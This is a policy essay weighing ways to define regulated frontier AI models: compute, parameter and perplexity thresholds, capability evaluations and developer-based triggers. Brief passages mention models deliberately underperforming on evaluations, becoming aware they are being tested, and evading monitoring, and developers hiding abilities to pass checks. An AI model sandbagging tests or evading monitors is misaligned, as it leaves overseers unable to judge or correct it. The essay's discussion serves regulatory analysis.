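| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
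| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Although several measures track risk better than compute, compute works well as a first filter because it is easy to measure, hard to evade and available early. These properties matter most at the first stage.

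Parameters are as easy to count as operations, but developers can change the parameter count without changing capability much, for example by pruning, which deletes the less useful parameters. Heim and Koessler also argue that a parameter threshold adds little to a compute threshold. If developers divide their compute between model size and data as the scaling laws recommend, the parameter count follows from the compute figure. When developers choose a different split, as Meta did with its 8-billion-parameter Llama, compute is still the better guide to capability.

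Training cost directly shows what a developer can afford, but Bommasani and colleagues consider it hard to compare across developers. Two companies can pay very different prices for the same run, especially if one rents its chips and the other owns them, and the price falls every year. The number of operations is the same regardless of who pays for the run. Cost can still be useful as a second condition, as in SB 1047.

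The number of users is a good indicator of the risk from accidents, since a faulty model used by millions can harm more people than one used by hundreds. It is a much weaker indicator of the risk from deliberate misuse, where a single user may be enough, and no indicator of the risk from a model stolen before release. It is also known only after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know it.

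Capability evaluations come closest to measuring what regulators care about. They include benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behavior. But small changes in a question's wording can change the score, and testers who fail to find an ability have not shown that the model lacks it. A developer can choose favorable tests, and a model can deliberately underperform. Outside testers also need much more access to a model than a cloud company needs to count chip-hours. Heim and Koessler therefore put evaluations at the second stage, after compute has narrowed the field.

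The main weakness of a fixed threshold is that it doesn't account for algorithmic progress. Effective compute would correct for this by measuring how much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. To calculate it, regulators would have to agree on a measure of performance, which brings back many of the problems with benchmarks. Heim and Koessler called the idea highly promising but advised regulators not to use it yet. Direct estimates of risk would be even better in principle, but they require a lot of expert judgment about events with little or no history.

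### What a filter saves

Without a threshold, governments would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news site Transformer published soon after the SB 1047 veto, argues that only the largest companies could afford the tests.

Suppose developers produce 1,000 new models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. Fully evaluating one model costs $200,000, and the result is always accurate. A compute threshold selects 30 models for evaluation. In one case the threshold misses one dangerous model, and in the other it misses five.

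| | No filter | Filter misses 1 of 10 | Filter misses 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models evaluated | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Total cost | $200 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Dangerous models found | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Cost per dangerous model found | $20 million | $0.67 million | $1.2 million |
| Harm per missed model at which the filter stops paying | n/a | $194 million | $38.8 million |

The filter saves $194 million in both cases, so its value depends on how much harm evaluating the missed models would have prevented. If it misses one model, the filter is worthwhile as long as that harm is below $194 million. If it misses five, the harm must average less than $38.8 million per model. A model with a 4% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, the level above which SB 53 treats damage as catastrophic, has an expected harm of $40 million. If each missed model carried that risk, the filter would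 be worthwhile with one miss but not with five.

Even in the second case, evaluating every model may not be the best remedy. If the five missed models are just below the threshold, the regulator could lower it to cover another 100 models and find all five for $20 million, or $4 million each. If they are scattered at random among the 970 unevaluated models, finding each one would take about 194 evaluations and cost $38.8 million. Lowering the threshold therefore helps only if the dangerous models are concentrated among the larger ones.

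The filter also affects which developers pay for evaluations. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for a training run of 10^24 operations cost about $700,000, so a $200,000 evaluation would add more than a quarter to that cost. The same evaluation would add 0.3% to the chip cost of a run of 10^26 operations.

Regulators have limited staff and money. Erben and colleagues feared that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 operations would outgrow the European Commission's capacity to assess them. They suggested focusing on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising the threshold to 10^26, a change the EU has not made.

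### The largest runs come first

The case for a compute filter depends on dangerous capabilities appearing first in the models with the largest training runs. If they do, regulators can learn of a new danger by testing a few models from a few companies. Transformer proposed setting a threshold above the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and below the amount expected for GPT-5. If tests of the models above the threshold found nothing dangerous, regulators could raise it for the next generation. If the tests did find a dangerous capability, governments and companies would have some time to prepare defenses before smaller models gained it too.

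This assumption supports using a threshold as an early warning, but a law meant to cover every dangerous model needs a stronger assumption. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, sets out two conditions for training thresholds to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and models that developers can train below the threshold must remain harmless. The second condition fails once models below the threshold become dangerous, even if larger models became dangerous first. Transformer's article deliberately leaves open what regulators should do then.

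Some recent evidence supports the weaker assumption. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines whether smaller models can catch up with larger ones by using more inference compute. Models with more training compute scored higher at every level of inference compute, and the gains from additional inference eventually leveled off. Cutting training compute by 90% required about 25 times as much inference compute. Still, Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference compute have become more important.

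## The case for defining models by capability or by developer

If training compute is becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do, a law could test for capability directly, or it could regulate the companies that build models instead of sorting the models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that government and industry mostly agree that the law should single out the most advanced AI systems. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to identify them.

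### Hooker's objections to compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, concluded in a 2024 essay that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that developers keep finding ways to improve a model without a larger training run, such as cleaner data, fine-tuning and extra computing while the model runs. She cites models with 8 billion parameters that easily outperformed models with 176 and 180 billion. These comparisons are stronger evidence against parameter thresholds than against compute thresholds, because a small model may have trained on more data.

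Hooker also doubts that anyone can choose the right number, because nobody can reliably predict the scale at which a dangerous ability will appear. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other abilities improve erratically. Each data point in a scaling law requires training a whole model, so researchers often fit the curve to fewer than 100 points, and small errors grow when they extrapolate far beyond the models they have tested. Legislation meant to last for years depends on that kind of extrapolation. She found no policy that explained why it used 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than some other number.

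Because of this unpredictability, supporters of compute thresholds want to watch the largest models, while Hooker expects dangerous models below the threshold.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a version of the argument for policymakers, adds that capability is an imperfect guide to risk. Two equally capable models can pose different risks if their developers trained them on different data, put them to different uses or did different amounts of safety work. This objection applies to capability-based definitions as well as to compute thresholds.

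### Ranking models against one another

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Doctors can use a fixed cutoff for low birth weight because the distribution of birth weights barely changes from year to year. Where a distribution shifts quickly, governments often use a relative measure. The European Union, for example, sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so the line rises as incomes do. Hooker suggests ranking models in a similar way and concentrating audits on the top 5 to 10%. Regulators would then have a steady number of models to examine each year, which would help new government safety institutes build expertise.

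The number of audits would depend on what counts as a model. If developers release 1,000 models in a year, the top 5% is 50 models. If the count includes every version that hobbyists fine-tune and post online, it could be 100,000 models, and the top 5% would be 5,000. A regulator also couldn't rank a model released in January against the rest of that year's models until the year was over. It could use the previous year's cutoff, but would then be applying an old standard to new models.

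Hooker proposes ranking models by an index of several measures, of which compute would be at most one. The index could include tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and regulators could change the measures as their concerns changed. But averaging the measures could hide a specialized danger. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 for hacking ability and 20, 40, 20 and 10 on four other measures. Its average is 37, well below that of a harmless model that scores 60 on everything. Regulators could find the dangerous model by using each model's highest score instead. Hooker partly addresses the problem with averaging by suggesting that regulators compare specialized models, such as biological ones, only with others of their kind.

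Some existing definitions are also relative to the most advanced models. The companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. On a strict reading, this covers only models that surpass all earlier ones. The EU AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" is wider because it includes models that match the most advanced ones. Neither definition contains a numerical threshold that must be updated as models improve.

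But a relative definition can exclude a model that is as dangerous as one it used to cover. Suppose the best model of one year can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and a small model gains the same ability two years later. By then the best models can do far more, so the small model neither matches nor exceeds them and falls outside both definitions, although a novice could use it to do just as much harm. The small model might add less risk than the first one did, since people could already get similar help elsewhere, but this argument is much weaker if the earlier model had safeguards and the small one is open-weight.

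A definition based on specific dangerous abilities avoids this problem. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier AI laws address. Some developers already use such definitions in their safety policies, specifying in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards and then testing for them. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in success rates between the two groups measures how much the model helps.

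### Executive Order 14409

The federal government adopted a voluntary, capability-based approach on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the order calls for a classified benchmarking process to determine whether an AI system's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency leads the work of developing that process, together with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of Defense. The order does not define "covered frontier model", and gave the agencies until August 1 to do so.

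Participating developers give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not set up a licensing system.

The 2023 order's definition excluded small models, however dangerous they were. A process based on cyber capabilities could cover a small model that is good at breaking into networks, unless the agencies add a size condition. The process could still miss a model that helps with biological weapons but is poor at hacking.

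Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on them. But it also prevents developers from running the same tests to see whether their models qualify, and the public from judging whether the agencies have set a sensible threshold. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

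The government has also acted on capability outside this voluntary process, when the Administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model that showed advanced cyber capabilities. Officials can therefore respond to what a model can do without a threshold written into law, but other developers could not tell from this case exactly which capabilities would lead the government to act.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

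In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that lies somewhere between training compute and tests of particular abilities. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by their perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss that scaling laws forecast. For a text of T tokens, the two quantities are:

loss = −(1/T) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each correct token)

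perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. At a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A better predictor can also compress text more, since a token takes one bit to store at a probability of one half and two bits at one quarter. Pachocki regards this ability to compress as the source of most of the intelligence in modern AI.

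Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities when loss, the logarithm of perplexity, falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what those abilities will be. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to become more aware that they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

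This is a proposal for the industry, but a legislature could use the same measure. Its main advantage over a compute threshold is that it accounts for better training methods. If a developer reaches the same loss with half the compute, its next model may fall below a compute threshold, but a loss limit would still cover it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Developers can also forecast loss before training, but they can't reliably forecast particular dangerous abilities.

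Regulators would first have to make the figures comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If the first splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,820, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. The second model appears to be far past Pachocki's window, although it is no better at prediction. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Both developers would also have to use the same passage. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

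Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), describes them.

The most serious drawback is that pre-training loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterward. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. A later model, o3, scored 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that its loss was also about the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed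 o3, the more capable model.

The second drawback is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give that letter a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but might not notice subtler ones without reading the training code and data, or training the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

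Kaplan also fears that limiting pre-training would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

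Pachocki acknowledged that his measure leaves out advances made after pre-training, is hard to compare across companies, and does not correspond to tests a developer could act on. He also acknowledged that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. The Kempner Institute's *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* describes 2026 research showing that the model with the lowest pre-training loss is not always the best one after post-training.

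Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of rules. They argue that leaving out reinforcement learning makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, and that developers could amend the standard as people found ways around it. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone agreed to relax it, those unused methods could produce a sudden jump in capability.

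Regulators looking for small, dangerous models would do modestly better with perplexity than with compute. Perplexity would cover an efficient model that predicts text as well as a much larger one. It would help little with a model that gained its dangerous skill from later training, or with one trained on proteins, whose ability to predict ordinary text is irrelevant.

### The trouble with relying on tests

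Tests of dangerous abilities would catch such models if the tests worked well and someone ran them. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI evaluations, warned that capability evaluations "are not on track for the role they are expected to play" in governance. Commitments that take effect when a model reaches a certain capability depend on measuring that capability accurately.

A test can easily understate what a model can do. In the Frontier Model Forum's simulated attack, for example, six of 20 novices with access to a model might succeed, compared with two of 20 without it. The success rate would be three times as high with the model, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in four even if the model made no difference. A regulator that demanded strong evidence would have to let the model pass. With 100 people in each group, the same difference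 in success rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the trial would need five times as many people.

Tests also go out of date. When researchers published MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in 2020, the best language model scored 43.9%. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so it is almost impossible to score much above 93% honestly. Suppose a law written in 2020 had covered every model scoring above 60%, well above the best score at the time. GPT-4 would have far exceeded that threshold three years later. A cutoff near the test's ceiling could hardly have separated the leading models. Any capability-based definition therefore needs an institution that keeps writing new tests.

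The timing of tests is a harder problem. Developers can test unfinished versions of a model during training, but later training can add abilities those versions lacked. A developer planning a training run therefore cannot know whether a capability-based law will apply to the result, and may not have hired the staff or built the security the law requires.

A law that applies only to dangerous models needs a way to decide which models to test. It can require every developer to run the tests, rely on developers to volunteer, as Executive Order 14409 does, or filter models by something easy to measure, such as compute. A compute filter would again exempt small models from testing.

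### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The case for regulating by developer is strongest for dangers that come from how a company works. A developer may guard its weights poorly, give an unreleased model too much access to its own computers, or ignore warning signs in its tests. These failures can involve any of its models, or several at once. A law that covers the company can require good security and risk management throughout, including for a small model distilled from a large one. It also covers capability added by reinforcement learning or more inference compute,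 because the duties do not depend on how a model became capable.

A company also has little doubt about whether such a law applies to it, since it knows its revenue and spending from its accounts. It cannot avoid the law by splitting a training run in two or using a more efficient training method. Most small companies would have no duties under the law.

The choice of trigger determines which companies the law would cover. A revenue trigger would include supermarkets and oil companies unless the law also required that the company develop advanced AI. It would also miss a well-funded start-up that has nothing to sell yet, as California's revenue tier does. A trigger based on spending on AI research would cover that start-up as soon as it began to spend heavily. But legislators would have to define "AI research" carefully, because a carmaker or a drug company might spend large sums on AI without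 building a general-purpose model. They would also have to decide how to treat companies that own their chips, which pay for them years before or after using them, while companies that rent chips pay as they use them.

A law covering only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research could miss a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips for that run costs about $70 million. The company could spend another $700 million on salaries and experiments and still be $230 million below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would cover this company but also many others. No plausible spending threshold would cover a company whose only large expense was a run of 10^24 operations, which costs about $700,000.

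The table applies three tests to four imaginary models, to show where they disagree.

| Model | Compute above 10^26 | Dangerous capability | Developer spends over $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's small model, dangerous | Missed | Covered if someone tests it | Covered |
| Large company's biggest model, harmless | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up's biggest model, above 10^26 and dangerous | Covered | Covered if someone tests it | Missed |
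| Start-up's small model, dangerous | Missed | Covered if someone tests it | Missed |

A developer-based law covers small models from large companies better than a compute threshold does, but it covers large models from small companies less well. Only a capability test can cover a small model from a start-up, and only if the start-up or someone else runs the test.

An article in Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, which the industry would run under government supervision. The article proposes that the organization's rules bind all frontier developers with the force of law. The organization could write detailed rules for its members' conduct, but it would still need to define "frontier developer" to decide whom to cover.

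### Small companies and open weights

How much harm a model can do does not depend on how much money its developer makes. Bommasani and colleagues advised California against general company-size thresholds partly for this reason. The cost of reaching a given capability also falls as training methods improve, so a much smaller company may later be able to produce a dangerous ability that only a billion-dollar company can produce today. A fixed spending trigger therefore goes out of date much as a fixed compute threshold does.

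Defining models by developer is even less reliable when the weights are open. A developer that gives its model away may earn little from it even if millions of people download it. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model for a new purpose, including a student with no revenue and a very small computing bill. A law could require the original developer to consider such retraining before release, but only if the developer is large enough for the law to cover.

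Legislators can combine the two approaches by requiring both conditions or either one. California requires both for its heaviest duties, which therefore cover fewer companies than either condition would alone. A law that applied when either condition was met would cover the small models of large companies and the large models of small companies, but not the small models of small companies.

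## Whether size still tracks capability

A law that exempts small models assumes they can't do much. That was reasonable in 2023, but developers have since learned to get the same capability from fewer parameters and less training compute. This undermines parameter thresholds sooner than compute thresholds, because a developer can shrink a model without any new method.

### How a small model matches a large one

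A developer can make up for a smaller model by training it on more data. The loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 shows how far this goes. With their published constants, for N parameters and D tokens, it reads:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the parameter term is 0.06 and the data term is 0.25, for a total predicted loss of 2.00. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with 15 trillion tokens, the terms are 0.17 and 0.08, for a total of 1.95. The Llama has 22 times fewer parameters, but its predicted loss is lower because GPT-3 was trained on far too little data. This order depends on the formula's constants. With the values Besiroglu and colleagues refitted in 2024, GPT-3's predicted loss is slightly lower than the Llama's.

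Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama took more than twice as much compute as training GPT-3, but more data alone can't bring a model that size level with the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.86 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited data, compared with 1.82 for the larger Llama. To close that gap, a developer has to change the formula's constants by filtering out bad text, improving the model's design or using distillation.

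The 2025 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index Report* lists Google's PaLM as the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in 2022. For 2024 it lists Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a 142-fold reduction in parameters. But DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has far fewer parameters than PaLM, had passed 60% about a week before PaLM did.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
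|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.5% |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 69.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 69% |

Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has about one-eighteenth as many parameters as Chinchilla, which came out two years earlier. That reduction is enough to take a model from well above the "tens of billions of parameters" threshold to well below it. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text, which probably helped it more on tests like MMLU than in ordinary use.

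Some later cases are more extreme. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, from July 2025, both scored at least 25 on an index of ten benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, although EXAONE has about 340 times fewer parameters. These scores don't show that the two models are equally useful. EXAONE can write out long reasoning before it answers, which Llama was not trained to do, and developers of small models have a strong incentive to train for well-known benchmarks.

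For 2026, the clearest case is Anthropic, which does not publish parameter counts but whose model lines, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 177.4 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability, compared with 169.9 for Fable 5, released in June, and 174.6 for Fable 5.1, released in August. The 7.5-point lead over Fable 5 is slightly larger than the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3 on the same measure. If Fable 5 was about as large as the current Fable, a smaller model overtook a larger one within three months.

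### Capability per parameter

Researchers, many of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have tried to turn such cases into a rate. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density by comparing it with a set of reference models:

density = parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well / actual parameters

A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) covered 29 open-weight base models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a roughly 12-fold gain per year. At that rate, a developer could match a 20-billion-parameter model with 1.6 billion parameters after one year and with 130 million after two.

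The two-year figure is hard to believe, partly because of the method's limits. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that it measures only relative density and relies on widely used benchmarks, because nobody can measure a model's absolute capability. The trend also follows the densest model at each date, which may be the one whose developer trained hardest for those benchmarks.

Density has also grown for some abilities and not for others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests how many facts 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, can recall. Models with ten times the parameters were about 15 percentage points more accurate. If the densing law applied to factual recall, models of a given size should have gained about 15 points per year. They gained about 1.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over the same period, models of a given size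 got much better at reasoning.

The number of parameters still limits how much information a model can store, but it is no longer a good guide to how well the model reasons. The storage limit is somewhat reassuring for a small model running offline, which may lack an obscure step in making a pathogen. It is much less reassuring if the model has web search or a folder of scientific papers, because it can look the step up.

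Tan and colleagues argue that larger models are worse at some security work. They gave normal and malicious web requests to the Pythia models, a family trained on the same data at different sizes, and found that larger models represented the two kinds of request more similarly. They attribute this to larger models being better at inferring what an input was meant to be, which leads them to internally correct the oddity that should have revealed the attack. On a separate benchmark of 1,000 cases drawn from code, network traffic, system logs and records of AI agents, mid-sized models scored highest of the 12 tested.

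Twelve models that differ in much more than size are weak evidence for a law. The theory also assumes without proof that a model's usable security information is the product of its general knowledge and the share of the warning signal it retains. Spotting an attack is a defensive skill, so the result does not show that small models are better at breaking into networks. StarCore's result is more relevant here, because this smaller model, fine-tuned on security data, beat the larger general ones.

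A fixed parameter threshold therefore fails before a compute threshold does. A parameter count doesn't reflect longer training, cleaner data, better methods or specialized fine-tuning, whereas a count of training operations reflects at least the longer training. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep shrinking their models, because smaller ones are cheaper to run, so models will drop below a parameter threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid the law. None of the threshold laws that followed the 2023 executive order uses a parameter count as its main test.

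### How fast the required compute falls

Compute thresholds have the same problem, but it develops more slowly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

Their main difficulty was that models from different years rarely take the same tests, because old tests become too easy. They solved it by giving every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and then fitting all the known scores at once:

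expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is a constant for each benchmark that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model one unit below should score 27%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models share benchmarks with each of them. With all the models on one scale, Ho and colleagues could ask how much less compute later models needed to reach the same capability. Anthropic's composite measure is an internal version of an index built this way.

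If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

compute needed = starting compute / g^t

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, for Ho and colleagues' figure and for lower and higher ones.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
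| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold per year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10^25 in December 2026. That is just above the European threshold and far below California's.

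The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier study that Ho led. It covered models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 22 months, or a 64-fold to 1.5-fold gain per year. The study also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had. It measured how well models predict text, so it left out gains from post-training.

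The higher figures come from looking only at the model that reached each score with the least compute. On Artificial Analysis's index, the compute used by those models fell roughly 16-fold to 60-fold per year between 2023 and 2025. The results are very noisy, with the yearly drop ranging from about twofold to about 30,000-fold depending on the score chosen.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A company at the frontier wants to know how much better methods will improve its next model, while a regulator wants to know how soon others can reach today's capability with less compute. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because the latecomer knows the goal is reachable and can train on text from models that have already reached it. Later models may also have trained on material close to the benchmarks, and many reason at length before answering, which moves some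 of the compute from training to use. Both effects inflate the high figures.

The rate of decline in training compute also depends heavily on the starting model. From PaLM to Phi-3-mini, training compute fell 34-fold in two years, or 5.8-fold per year. From Chinchilla, which scored almost as well as PaLM with less than a quarter of the compute, the drop was 7.8-fold, or 2.8-fold per year. PaLM was inefficient for its score, so any trend that starts from it looks steep.

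Some improvements also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts designs save 10% at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. He says a company probably measures its progress by comparing the operations its new model took with the number its older methods would have needed to do as well. If its 2026 model took 3 × 10^25 operations and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26, the gain is about threefold. If the company had instead run its 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

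Davidson asks whether AI could speed up its own development, but the point also applies to thresholds. Regulators worry that smaller training runs will come to produce the same capabilities, and some of the newest methods help less at those sizes. Extending a sixfold trend to runs several powers of ten smaller may therefore overstate how quickly they become dangerous.

I would still not put much weight on the dispute when judging a fixed threshold.

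Even if the compute needed for a given capability falls only threefold per year, it falls tenfold in about two years, and legislatures rarely revise a law faster than that.

### Falling loss since early 2026

The pre-training losses OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that progress has recently sped up. The losses were measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the figures for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

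Loss can fall because a developer uses more compute or because it uses compute better, and only better use makes a compute threshold go out of date. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that both contributed to the fast fall in loss. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and loss would fall more slowly once it had used up the backlog.

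The losses of Anthropic's own models give this explanation some support. They fell by about 0.020 per year from the first Claude model in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026. From then until November, they fell by about 0.022 per year counting only released models, or 0.043 including the best internal model. The rate at most roughly doubled, whereas OpenAI's changed sevenfold. This comparison is rough because the two companies measure loss on different text and there are few data points.

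A faster fall in pre-training loss has not brought an equally sharp rise in measured capability either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs, which affects their benchmark scores but not their pre-training loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

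### Anthropic's models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave the most direct evidence so far that the American threshold misses leading models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said the same on social media, specifying that he meant models "that have pushed the frontier of capabilities" and that many had used considerably less. He added that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

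According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan says better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, so total training compute is now a much worse indicator of what a model can do than pre-training loss is. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

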